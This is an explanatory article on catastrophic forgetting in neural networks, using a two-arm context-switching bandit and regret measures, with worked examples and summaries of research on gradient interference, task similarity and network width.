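# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks and how context-switching bandit tasks reveal it

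## What are catastrophic forgetting and a context-switching bandit?

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, happens when later training causes an artificial neural network to lose much of the performance it learned earlier. A network learns one task well, trains on another, and then fails at the first, often after only a little new training. A context-switching bandit is a small decision task that makes this loss visible. A learner repeatedly chooses between a few options, the option that gives the most reward changes from time to time, and earlier conditions come back. If training on the newer condition has erased what the learner knew about handling the older one, its rewards drop each time the older condition returns, until the learner relearns how to handle it.

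### Weights, corrections and the order of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, which passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer's output is the network's answer. What the network learns is spread across all the weights, and most weights have some effect on most answers, so no single weight holds a fact the way a cell in a table does.

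Training sets the weights through small corrections. The network produces an answer, a loss function scores how far that answer lies from the right one, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Every weight then takes a short step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

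Here η, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.01. Many thousands of such steps turn random weights into useful ones.

Each training step is computed only from the examples used in that step, so the order of the examples matters. If a programmer shuffles the data for two tasks together, corrections for one alternate with corrections for the other, and the weights settle on values that work for both. If all the data for the first task come before any of the data for the second, the network gets no corrections on the first task during the later stage of training and may come to fail at it completely. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples alternate, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*.

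People can learn two tasks better by practising them one at a time than by switching between them. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to plant trees in two gardens. In one garden, how well a tree did depended only on how leafy it was, and in the other, only on how dense its branches were. Some participants practised one garden for hundreds of trials and then the other, while the rest switched gardens from trial to trial. The blocked group did better on a final test that mixed the gardens, even though the mixed group had trained under the conditions of the test. Standard neural networks, by contrast, fail after blocked training and reach top performance after mixed training.

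### From addition sums to a general problem

In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks, expected new learning to interfere only a little with old learning. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes required by a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used arithmetic to test a neural network for catastrophic forgetting, an experiment described in French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first learned the 17 "ones" sums, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. It then trained on the 17 "twos" sums alone. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and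 by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the ones right. Early training on the twos disrupted even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both lists.

People also forget, but more slowly than the networks did. In a classic 1959 experiment, Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers' memory of the first list faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network in a similar way, adding a marker to its input to distinguish the two lists. After the amount of practice on the second list that left people remembering about half of the first, the network remembered almost none of it. The network easily learned both lists when trained on them together. McCloskey and Cohen used the word "catastrophic" for this difference between gradual and abrupt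 forgetting.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar result with a different kind of memory test. The networks studied items one after another and quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Separately from this forgetting, they often became worse at distinguishing studied items from unstudied ones as learning went on.

French's review traced catastrophic forgetting to the shared weights that made these networks attractive. Sharing weights lets a network generalise to new examples and cope with damaged input, but it also means that every later correction can disturb everything the network has learned. The review noted that forgetting depends on the material. McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that interference disappeared when a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, because new items then resembled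 what it had already learned. A network can also fail a test while retaining some of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long networks took to relearn old material, and often found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything recovered it very quickly. Psychologists call this effect "savings". Later studies found cases of forgetting without savings.

Deeper networks still have this problem. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports that when ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, was trained on ten groups of images one after another with no protection against forgetting, its accuracy on the earlier groups collapsed. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) still lists forgetting as a central unsolved problem in machine learning, more than three decades after the addition experiment.

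Freezing a network's weights would stop the forgetting, but the network could then learn nothing new. The weights must be stable enough to preserve old knowledge but flexible enough to take in new knowledge, a tension known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. Using a separate network for every task also prevents forgetting, but what the system learns on one task cannot help with the next, and something must tell it which network to use. Training on all past data together works, and van de Ven and colleagues note that companies often retrain the whole network from scratch when new data arrive, which takes a great deal of computation.

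### Bandit tasks and regret

A bandit task is a repeated choice among options, called arms, in which the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine, because the learner is like a gambler facing several machines that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), each arm has its own fixed distribution of rewards, which the learner does not know at the start. The learner must trade off exploring, which means trying arms to learn about their rewards, against exploiting, which means choosing the arm that looks best so far.

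Regret measures a learner's performance as the expected reward it loses by not choosing the best arm, summed over trials. For example, a news site might have two headlines for the same story. Readers click the first 30% of the time and the second 20% of the time, but the site's algorithm doesn't know these rates at the start. Showing only the first headline to 100 visitors would bring 30 clicks on average. An algorithm that shows it to 60 visitors and the second to 40 can expect 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 26 clicks, so its regret is 4, or 0.1 for each time it shows the second headline. Because regret is calculated from expected rewards, a reader who happens to click the weaker headline does not lower it.

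### Two arms, two contexts

Fixed rewards give a learner nothing to forget. The simplest bandit that can show forgetting has two arms and two contexts, where a context is the condition that fixes which arm pays best for a stretch of trials. Each arm pays either 1 or 0, with these probabilities of paying 1:

| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Arm 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The contexts alternate on the schedule A, B, A, B, each lasting for a block of trials. In either context, the best arm gives an average reward of 0.8 and the other gives 0.2, so every wrong choice adds 0.6 to the regret. Suppose a block lasts 100 trials. A learner that settles on arm 1 has almost no regret in the A blocks and a regret of 60 in each B block. Its average reward over the whole schedule is 0.5 per trial, the same as choosing at random. To do well, a learner needs two strategies, one for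 each context, where a strategy is a mapping from what the learner observes to what it chooses.

The schedule's three switches do not all test the same thing. When B first arrives, the learner has no strategy for B to lose, so any regret comes from ordinary learning. When A returns in the third block, a learner that has kept its strategy for A can use it again, while one that has overwritten it must start afresh. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2019) formalise this difference in *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* by counting both how often the best action changes and how many distinct best actions occur. The A, B, A, B schedule, for example, has four blocks but only two best arms. A sequence that keeps returning to a few old actions should be easier for a learner that remembers them.

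Animal experiments have also returned subjects to an earlier task. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They shifted back to 40 seconds no faster than they had shifted to 8, and French took this as a sign that the 8-second training had erased the earlier learning. The comparison is loose because the two shifts run in opposite directions. Rats that had first learned both durations together later switched quickly from one to the other, which gives French's interpretation more support.

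A context may be signalled or hidden. If a red light accompanies A and a green light accompanies B, the learner can tell at once that a switch has happened. It can still forget, since a long run of green trials may alter the weights that produce its response to red. McCloskey and Cohen's word-pair network forgot the first list even though its input included such a marker. If the context is hidden, the learner must infer it from its rewards. Arm 1 gives no reward on 20% of pulls in context A and on 80% in context B, so a single failure is four times as likely in B but is only weak evidence of a switch. Even a learner that remembers both strategies perfectly will therefore lose some reward after a hidden switch, before it has seen enough failures to change its choice.

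The word "context" is confusing here because most of the literature on "contextual bandits" gives it another meaning. Slivkins uses it to mean what the algorithm observes before it chooses, such as a website visitor's location. In *Deep Neural Linear Bandits* (2019), each context consists of nine measurements from a space shuttle flight. "Input" is a clearer name for such an observation. Inputs can change on every trial without changing the rule that links them to rewards, whereas a context switch changes that rule. An input such as a red or green light can reveal the context, but when the context is hidden, the input contains no information about it.

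A bandit is a more demanding test of memory than the usual benchmarks for forgetting. Those typically split a set of labelled images into groups, train a network on each group once, and then check its accuracy on the earlier groups. The label gives the right answer for every image, and a mistake only lowers the score. A bandit learner sees only the reward for the arm it pulls. If it keeps pulling arm 1 after A gives way to B, it can learn that arm 1 has become worse, but it must risk a pull of arm 2 to learn about that arm. Its choices also determine its training data, so a damaged strategy can keep collecting the wrong data. Every trial counts towards regret, so the effect of forgetting appears while the network is still learning. *Deep Neural Linear Bandits* tracked regret trial by trial for networks with a limited memory of past data, and forgetting showed up as peaks in the curve.

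## Why does learning a second strategy erase the first?

Training on context B corrects only the errors in B, but it changes the same weights that store the strategy for A. Some of these changes do no harm, and a few improve the old strategy. The effect on A depends on the directions in which training on each context moves the weights.

### Gradient interference

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Let θ stand for the weights, L_A and L_B for the losses in the two contexts, and g_A and g_B for their gradients. One training step on B moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg_B. If the step is small, the change in any loss is roughly the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's slope times the distance it moved. Each weight moves by −η times its entry in g_B, so

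L_A(θ − ηg_B) ≈ L_A(θ) − η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Training on B lowers the loss on A if this sum is positive and raises it if the sum is negative. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) derives the same rule and calls the two cases "synergy" and "interference."

In a network with only two weights, suppose the gradients are g_A = (2, 1) and g_B = (1, −3). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1. With η = 0.01, a gradient step on B lowers the loss on B by about 0.1 and raises the loss on A by about 0.01. The step lowers the first weight, which reduces the loss in both contexts. It also raises the second weight, which reduces the loss on B but increases the loss on A by more than the change in the first weight reduces it.

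The sign is easiest to interpret when a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient is then the error times the input, so the dot product is

(error in A) × (error in B) × (input in A · input in B)

Interference therefore occurs only when the inputs for the two contexts overlap and their errors have opposite signs. If the prediction is too low in context A and too high in context B, correcting the error in B lowers both predictions, which makes the one for A worse.

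*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied how closely the correct answers for two tasks matched on the same inputs. When the tasks were identical, their gradients pointed the same way and there was no forgetting. Forgetting was greatest when the tasks had opposite answers and their gradients pointed in opposite directions. A second task halfway between these extremes caused much less forgetting than the opposite task. A bandit with a hidden context resembles the case of opposite answers, because the input stays the same while the better arm changes.

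### A worked example with two arms

The two-arm bandit from earlier is small enough to work out in full. Arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.8 in context A and 0.2 in context B, and arm 2 gives 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. The learner predicts each arm's value from a constant 1, a cue for A and a cue for B. The cue for the current context has strength s and the other cue is 0, so the input is (1, s, 0) in A and (1, 0, s) in B. Each arm has its own three weights, which start at zero, and the learner prefers the arm with the higher prediction.

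Now suppose the learner's prediction for an arm in B is too high by an amount e. A training step subtracts ηe from the weight on the constant input and ηes from the weight on B's cue. The prediction in B falls by ηe(1 + s²). The prediction in A falls by ηe, because the constant is the only input that the two contexts share. The ratio of these two changes is the overlap:

κ = 1 / (1 + s²)

When the learner adds to an arm's value in one context, it also adds a fraction κ of that amount to the arm's value in the other. This fraction is close to 0 when the cue is strong and 1 when there is no cue.

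Train both arms in A until their predictions match their average rewards, and then do the same in B. The predictions go through these stages:

| Stage | Arm 1 in A | Arm 2 in A | Arm 1 in B | Arm 2 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training in A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8κ | 0.2κ |
| After training in B | 0.8 + κ(0.2 − 0.8κ) | 0.2 + κ(0.8 − 0.2κ) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

When training in B begins, arm 1's prediction there is 0.8κ, and it has to reach 0.2. It changes by 0.2 − 0.8κ, and a fraction κ of that change carries over to A. The same reasoning gives arm 2's value. Subtracting arm 2's final prediction in A from arm 1's gives the value gap when A returns:

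gap = 0.6(1 − κ − κ²)

Before training in B, the gap was 0.6. The κ term arises because the preference for arm 2 learned in B partly carries over to A. The κ² term arises because training in A had already given the learner a preference for arm 1 in B. Training in B has to undo that preference, and part of that change also carries over to A.

| Cue strength s | Overlap κ | Arm 1 in A | Arm 2 in A | Gap | Preferred arm in A |
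|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.150 | Arm 1 (right) |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.448 | 0.712 | −0.264 | Arm 2 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | −0.600 | Arm 2 (wrong) |

The gap reaches zero when κ + κ² = 1, so κ = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which corresponds to a cue strength of about 0.79. The predictions worsen smoothly as the overlap grows, but the choice flips abruptly at this threshold. Just below it, a learner has lost almost all of its preference for arm 1 but still chooses correctly every time. At κ = 1, the values from B have completely replaced those from A. The input is then identical in both contexts, so one set of weights cannot give two different answers, however those weights are protected.

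The example also shows a limit of the first-order rule, which describes one small step from one set of weights, while forgetting builds up over many steps. At the moment of the switch, the predictions for A are exact, so g_A is zero and the rule predicts no harm. With s = 1 and η = 0.1, arm 1's prediction in B starts at 0.4, which is 0.2 too high. The first step lowers it to 0.36 and also lowers the prediction in A from 0.8 to 0.78. From then on, the prediction is too low in A and too high in B, so the dot product is negative and every further step increases the error in A.

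### What changes when the learner chooses its own data

The calculation assumes that both arms receive full training in both contexts, but a bandit learner stops learning about an arm once it stops pulling it. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem that this link between what a learner knows and what data it collects causes in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. When the agent also shares weights between the things it has to learn, it can learn them one at a time, with long plateaus in between, even where learning them together would work better.

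For the two-arm learner, the arms it pulls in B affect how much it remembers of A. A learner that quickly finds arm 2 in B and pulls nothing else leaves arm 1's weights unchanged, and its gap on returning to A is 0.6 − 0.8κ + 0.2κ². A learner that always pulls the arm with the higher prediction may instead never try arm 2 in B, because arm 1's prediction there settles near 0.2 while arm 2's stays lower, at 0.2κ. In that case, the gap is 0.6 + 0.2κ − 0.8κ².

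| Overlap κ | Gap in A after training both arms in B | Gap after training only arm 2 | Gap after training only arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | −0.264 | 0.088 | 0.248 |
| 1 | −0.600 | 0 | 0 |

Fully training both arms does the most damage to the strategy for A. At κ = 0.8, the learner's preference reverses only if both arms change. A learner that stays on arm 1 preserves much of its strategy for A only because it never learns one for B, so it loses 0.6 per trial in B. Most learners fall in between, since they have to pull arm 1 several times in B before they find out that it has become worse, and exploration adds a few more pulls.

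A learner that chooses its own data can also recover more slowly when A returns. With full training and κ = 0.8, the learner starts by pulling arm 2, which it values at 0.712. Arm 2's rewards average 0.2, so its prediction eventually drops below arm 1's 0.448, and the learner tries arm 1 again. If bad luck has pushed arm 1's prediction below 0.2, the learner may not return to it for a long time, because arm 2's prediction will settle around 0.2. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) notes that the average reward a bandit algorithm records for each arm tends to be below the true average. This happens because an arm with poor early rewards gets few further pulls that could correct its estimate, whereas an overrated arm gets many.

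### Interference inside larger networks

In deep networks, the overlap lies in the hidden layers and changes during training, instead of coming from a single shared input like the constant 1. In 1991, Robert French proposed measuring it by activation overlap, which compares how strongly two inputs activate the same hidden units. A more recent measure, pairwise interference, compares the gradients that two examples produce. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) points out that researchers can calculate both at every training step, whereas a test of retention has to wait until the network has trained on another task.

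*A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues, 2026) reports that overlap in trained networks is concentrated in a small part of the weights. A layer's weights form a matrix, which can be split into modes. Each mode responds to one pattern in the layer's input and produces one pattern in its output, with a certain strength. In a random matrix, nearly all these strengths lie within a predictable range. Training pushes the strengths of some modes outside this range, and these modes make up the "spectral edge". The researchers trained three networks on four tasks each: a small network on robot-arm skills, ResNet-18 on groups of images, and the language model GPT-2 on English, mathematics, computer code and German.

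They then undid parts of the weight changes from a later task. Undoing the changes that involved the edge lowered the loss on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons, while undoing changes that involved the same number of randomly chosen ordinary modes helped far less. The new task's inputs and errors lined up with the old edge before training on that task began, so the first corrections were bound to fall on modes that earlier tasks relied on. The constant input plays the same role in the two-arm learner, where it carries corrections for B to the values for A. In the layers that Kallel and colleagues examined most closely, most of the upper edge survived from one task to the next even while the loss on earlier tasks rose, so a network can apparently keep its main modes and still get worse at old tasks.

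Most large networks also train with momentum, so each step combines the current gradient with a fading sum of earlier ones. The first-order rule still holds if the optimiser's actual step replaces −ηg_B, but the current gradient alone may give the wrong sign. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained small language models to classify the sentiment of sentences and then to sort news stories by topic. In all 18 runs, the models came to assign less probability to the old task's answer words, although in 16 they became better at telling those answers apart.

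The team recalculated 13 of the runs update by update. In every one, the stored gradients on balance pushed probability away from the old answers, while the current gradients pushed it back. The harm came mainly from older gradients of the new task, calculated when the weights were different. In longer runs, resetting the stored gradients partway through led to a lower loss on the old task. This is good evidence that the optimiser contributes to forgetting, although the experiments used small models and a single pair of tasks.

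### Does forgetting grow with task similarity?

Similar tasks have overlapping inputs, which makes interference possible, but they also tend to have similar answers, which reduces the errors that drive it. In an early set of controlled experiments, Bell and Lawrence trained networks on sequences of tasks with striped patterns and handwritten digits (*Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2021). Only some of the sequences caused forgetting. The best predictor was the largest entry in the first gradient on the new task. The larger it was, the more the loss on the old task rose. In the two-arm learner, the first gradient is large when the values carried over from A are badly wrong in B.

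Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, found an exact solution for a simple case, in which a linear model learns one task to convergence and then a second with the same answers but partly scrambled inputs. If the model has far more weights than the task needs, the worst-case expected forgetting (on a normalised scale) is α²(1 − α)². Here α is the share of the input space that the scrambling affects. Forgetting is zero when the tasks are identical, nearly zero when they have almost nothing in common, and highest at α = 0.5. If the model has only just enough weights, forgetting is 2α, so it rises steadily as the tasks become less similar.

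The two-arm learner reproduces the humped curve if an arm gives the same reward r in both contexts. After training in A, its prediction in B is κr. Training in B adds the missing (1 − κ)r, and κ(1 − κ)r of that spills over into A, where the prediction was already right. The squared error in A is κ²(1 − κ)²r², which is the same formula with κ = 1 − α. If the arms swap values instead, the gap in A shrinks steadily as κ rises from 0 to 1. "Similarity" therefore covers both how alike the inputs are and how well the answers agree, and forgetting is worst when the inputs are alike and the answers conflict.

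More recent theory largely fits this account. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) finds the least forgetting when two tasks use separate features, and the most when they share features but use them in misaligned ways. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network that learns to imitate one fixed "teacher" network and then another. In this network, the effect of similarity also depends on how far training on the first teacher has gone. If the switch comes before the learner's hidden units have specialised on particular features of the first teacher, forgetting peaks when the teachers are moderately similar. If the units have already specialised, forgetting falls steadily as the teachers become more alike.

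In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) prove upper limits on forgetting that never fall as the best weights for two tasks move further apart. This is consistent with the humped curve, because an upper limit can keep rising while forgetting itself peaks and then declines. Cao and colleagues say that their limits cannot capture such a peak.

### Does a wider network forget less?

Experiments disagree on whether wider networks forget less. More units in each layer might give a network more room to keep two strategies apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2022 that wider networks forgot less, but Wenger and colleagues found in 2023 that the benefit disappeared after longer training. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, traced the disagreement to how much the hidden layers change during training. In "lazy" training, the hidden features barely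 change and the network behaves much like a linear model with fixed inputs, while in "rich" training the features adapt to the task.

Graldi and colleagues found that widening a network reduced forgetting when the scaling made wider networks lazier, but not when it kept the features adapting at any width. They also varied the amount of feature learning directly, from 0 for fully lazy training to 1 for rich training. On a sequence of image tasks, final performance was best at about 0.1, and forgetting rose sharply at higher settings. The best setting was closer to 1 when the tasks were more alike, because features learned for one task were useful for the next.

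Their theory extends the first-order rule to a whole training run. The rate of forgetting depends on the errors on old examples, the errors on new examples, and a kernel that measures how much a correction on one example changes the answer to another. The kernel corresponds to κ in the two-arm learner, but it can change as the features change.

Width also has a limited effect in the first explicit bounds on forgetting for neural networks trained by gradient descent, from Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. The network has one hidden layer of units that square their inputs. In each task, it sorts noisy points into two classes that no straight line can separate, and different tasks place their points along perpendicular directions. Leaving out constants and some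 logarithmic factors, the rise in an earlier task's training loss is at most about

ηT√K / (d√n) + ηT√K / (d² × a power of log d) + η²T²K² / √m

where K is the number of tasks, d the number of inputs, n the number of examples per task, T the number of training steps per task and m the width.

Width appears only in the last term, so even an infinitely wide network can forget if it has too few examples. The proof guarantees that forgetting vanishes when the number of examples n grows roughly as d²K and the width m as d⁸K⁴. For d = 10 inputs and K = 2 tasks, d⁸K⁴ is 1.6 billion hidden units, ignoring constants. That width is sufficient, but the experiments needed far less. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 units reduced forgetting, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference.

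The bounds cover lazy training on unrelated tasks, which is a favourable case. A hidden switch in a bandit task is much less favourable because the same inputs now require conflicting answers, and widening the network cannot help it give two answers to one input.

The amount of data matters too, though two of these papers seem to disagree about its effect. Taheri and colleagues found that giving later tasks more examples reduced forgetting of the first, while Cao and colleagues found that networks did better overall with less data per task. The number of training steps probably explains the difference. Taheri and colleagues kept that number fixed as they added examples, and found that doubling it increased the loss on the first task after training on later tasks. Cao and colleagues passed through the data once, so more data meant more steps. A simple bandit learner is closer to the single-pass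 case, since it usually takes one training step per reward. A longer stay in context B then gives it more chances to overwrite what it learned in A.

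## How does regret after a switch measure forgetting?

The gap between two arm values is easy to calculate for a learner with six weights, but a large network has no such simple record of its strategy. Regret can measure forgetting without looking inside the network, because it depends only on the learner's choices and the arms' average rewards, which the experimenter knows.

### Static regret, switching regret and regret per visit

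Let μ_t(a) be the average reward of arm a on trial t, and a_t the arm the learner chooses. The classical measure, static regret, compares the learner with the best single arm over all T trials:

static regret = max over arms a of Σ μ_t(a) − Σ μ_t(a_t)

The best single arm is a poor benchmark when the best arm changes. In the A, B, A, B schedule with 100 trials per block, either arm alone earns 200 on average. A learner that pulls the old arm for 20 trials after each of the three switches, and otherwise always chooses correctly, earns 320 − 3 × 20 × 0.6 = 284. Its static regret is therefore 200 − 284 = −84, which looks better than perfect even though the learner was slow to adapt after every switch. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), which uses bandits to tune communication between processors, calls static regret meaningless in such cases.

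Switching regret uses a stronger benchmark, a sequence of arms i_1, …, i_T that may change a limited number of times:

switching regret = max over allowed sequences of Σ μ_t(i_t) − Σ μ_t(a_t)

Luo and colleagues allow S − 1 changes, which divide the trials into S stretches with one arm each. The same learner gets a different score for each limit:

| Changes allowed | Reward of the best sequence | Learner's regret |
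|---|---|---|
| 0 (static regret) | 200 | −84 |
| 1 | 260 | −24 |
| 2 | 260 | −24 |
| 3 | 320 | 36 |

With three changes, the benchmark can follow the best arm throughout. Switching regret then equals the ordinary sum of the learner's losses, which many papers call dynamic regret:

regret = Σ [μ*_t − μ_t(a_t)]

Here μ*_t is the highest average reward available on trial t. Even this sum treats a switch to a new context and a return to an old one alike. To separate them, the experimenter can split it by visit, meaning one unbroken stretch of trials in a context. If visit v runs from trial s to trial e, then

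regret of visit v = Σ from t = s to e of [μ*_t − μ_t(a_t)]

post-switch regret of visit v = Σ from t = s to s + W − 1 of [μ*_t − μ_t(a_t)]

The second formula counts only the first W trials, when the effects of a switch are strongest.

Regret after a switch is different from a "switching cost", which is a penalty the learner incurs each time it changes arms. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) adds one unit to static regret for each change. Such a penalty could represent, for example, the reception that a device monitoring wireless channels loses while it retunes. In a schedule with ten context switches, a learner with perfect knowledge would have no regret but would incur a penalty of 10. A learner that never left arm 1 would incur no penalty but would lose 0.6 on every trial in context B. The penalty therefore measures how often a learner changes arms, not what it remembers.

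### A worked example with ten switches

Suppose a learner stores one value per arm and corrects it after each pull:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

It usually pulls the arm with the higher value. Since both contexts share the same two values, this learner has an overlap of 1. After a long stay in A, arm 1 has a value of 0.8 and arm 2 a value of 0.2. When B arrives, arm 1 starts paying 0.2 on average, and after n more pulls its value is, on average,

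0.2 + 0.6(0.9)^n

The learner keeps choosing arm 1 until arm 2 has the higher estimated value. Suppose it tries arm 2 once, soon after the switch. Arm 2 now gives an average reward of 0.8, so this pull raises its estimated value to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26. Arm 1's estimated value falls below 0.26 once (0.9)^n is less than 0.1, where n is the number of times the learner has pulled arm 1 since the switch. This first happens at n = 22. The learner loses 0.6 on each of those pulls, for a regret of about 13. When A returns, the same thing happens with the arms reversed, adding another 13. Over ten switches, the total regret is about 130.

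A second learner stores a separate table of values for each context. On its first visit to B it has no stored values for that context, so we assume its regret is also 13. Every later switch returns it to a context it has already visited. If it takes five trials to identify the context, its regret for that switch is 5 × 0.6 = 3.

| | One table of values | Two tables of values |
|---|---|---|
| First visit to B | 13.2 | 13.2 |
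| Each revisit | 13.2 | 3.0 |
| All ten switches (one first visit, nine revisits) | 132 | 40.2 |

Five trials is a plausible recognition time. Five pulls of arm 1 in B typically bring four failures and one success. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of B by four and the success divides them by four, so the odds rise 64-fold. This makes B the more likely explanation unless switches are very rare.

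The calculation makes several simplifications, including replacing random rewards of 0 or 1 with their averages. In a real run, the values fluctuate. *RoMeRL* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, derives a long-run variance of ησ²/(2 − η) for a value updated this way, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the reward variance. With η = 0.1 and an arm that gives a reward 80% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.09. This is larger than the 0.06 by which the exploratory pull raises arm 2, so in any single run the learner may switch arms well before or well after trial 22.

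The example also depends on exploration, because the learner would keep choosing arm 1 in B if it never tried arm 2. After the learner changes to arm 2, its estimate of arm 1's value stays at about 0.26 unless further pulls lower it to 0.2. If the estimate stays at 0.26, the next changeover takes 16 trials instead of 22. The example assumes that the learner explores enough to settle both estimates before the next context switch, but does not count the regret this exploration adds. It also leaves out learning in the first block and assumes that the second learner never confuses the two contexts.

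### Why the total can hide forgetting

A learner's total regret includes regret from learning each context for the first time, from relearning it and from exploring. Two learners can reach the same total from different mixes of these, and a forgetful learner can even have a lower total than one that forgets less.

*RoMeRL* reports a small experiment in which the learner that forgot had lower total regret. The task had ten arms, of which the best paid off 95% of the time and the others 5%. One arm was best for 100 trials, three others were then best for 25 trials each, and the first arm became best again for a final 100. Every learner could remember only two arms. One kept the two arms with the most successes overall, and another kept the two that had succeeded most recently. Over 500 runs, the second learner had 23% less total regret because it adapted faster during the 25-trial periods.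 But it had overwritten the original best arm by the time that arm became best again, and took 50% longer to recover it.

A third learner kept one arm of each kind. Its total regret was 31% lower than the first learner's, and it recovered the original arm 74% faster. Memory does lower total regret when there is enough to gain from it, but we can't tell from the total which part of the improvement came from memory.

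Even low regret straight after a switch does not prove that a learner has remembered anything. In the worked example, the learner with one table changes over after n pulls, where n is the smallest number for which (1 − η)^n is less than η. Its cost therefore depends heavily on the learning rate:

| Learning rate η | Trials before changing over | Regret per switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 | 275 |
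| 0.1 | 22 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 |

The learner with η = 0.5 forgets fastest of the three, but it has the least regret because it also relearns fastest. With real, random rewards, it would also abandon good arms after a bit of bad luck. All three learners have as much post-switch regret on a later visit as on the first, so dividing the later regret by the first gives a ratio of 1. For the learner with two tables, the ratio is 3/13.2, or about 0.23. A ratio near 1 means that earlier experience with the context didn't help, and a ratio near 0 means that the learner could use almost all of that experience immediately.

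The visits compared in the ratio must start from similar conditions. On its first visit to A, the learner has no preference for either arm, but on a return to A it must first overcome its preference for arm 2. Comparing those two visits would make the learner look more forgetful than it is. The first and later visits to B are a fairer comparison because they all follow a stay in A. Regret can also fall on later visits because the learner gets better at handling switches in general. Introducing a new context late in the schedule can test for this.

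It helps to report regret for every visit to a context, because comparing only the first two can miss later changes in how quickly a network forgets. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) describes a network that kept returning to old image-classification tasks. It had to retrain on them each time, but it forgot them more slowly as training went on.

### Choices in building a test

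The length of a visit matters most, because a learner can only forget a strategy it has had time to learn. If visits lasted 20 trials, the learner with one table would still prefer arm 1 when A first returned. Its regret there would be zero, which looks like perfect memory but happens only because it never learned to handle B.

The time between visits to the same context also matters. *RoMeRL* argues that a learner with a single memory span faces conflicting demands when a context is absent for longer than each visit lasts. The span must be short enough for the learner to adapt within a visit, but long enough for it to remember a context until that context returns. The ten-arm experiment created this conflict because each visit lasted 25 trials, but the original best arm did not become best again for 75. Two contexts that alternate in equal blocks are an easier test, because each is absent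 for only one block at a time.

Another weakness of using two contexts with two arms is that a learner can do well by changing arms after a few failures and remembering nothing else, because when the current arm starts failing, the other must be the right one. With ten arms, a failure leaves nine candidates, so remembering which arm was best before is more useful. The two-arm version is still useful for comparisons with animals. *A microsimulation model of behaviour change calibrated to reversal learning data* (2024) simulates an experiment in which guppies choose between two discs, one with food underneath. The reward changes sides ten times over eleven periods, the same number of switches as in the worked example.

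Another choice is whether to signal the context. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* reports that networks trained on a reversing bandit chose the wrong arm less often when their input marked the end of each 100-trial episode, the point at which the rewards reversed. Running the same schedule with and without the signal helps separate memory from recognition, since the extra regret without it comes mostly from the time it takes to recognise the switch. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of learners that adapt through the history in their input, warns against treating the two versions as evidence of the same ability. When changes are clearly announced, a learner may succeed just by following the signal.

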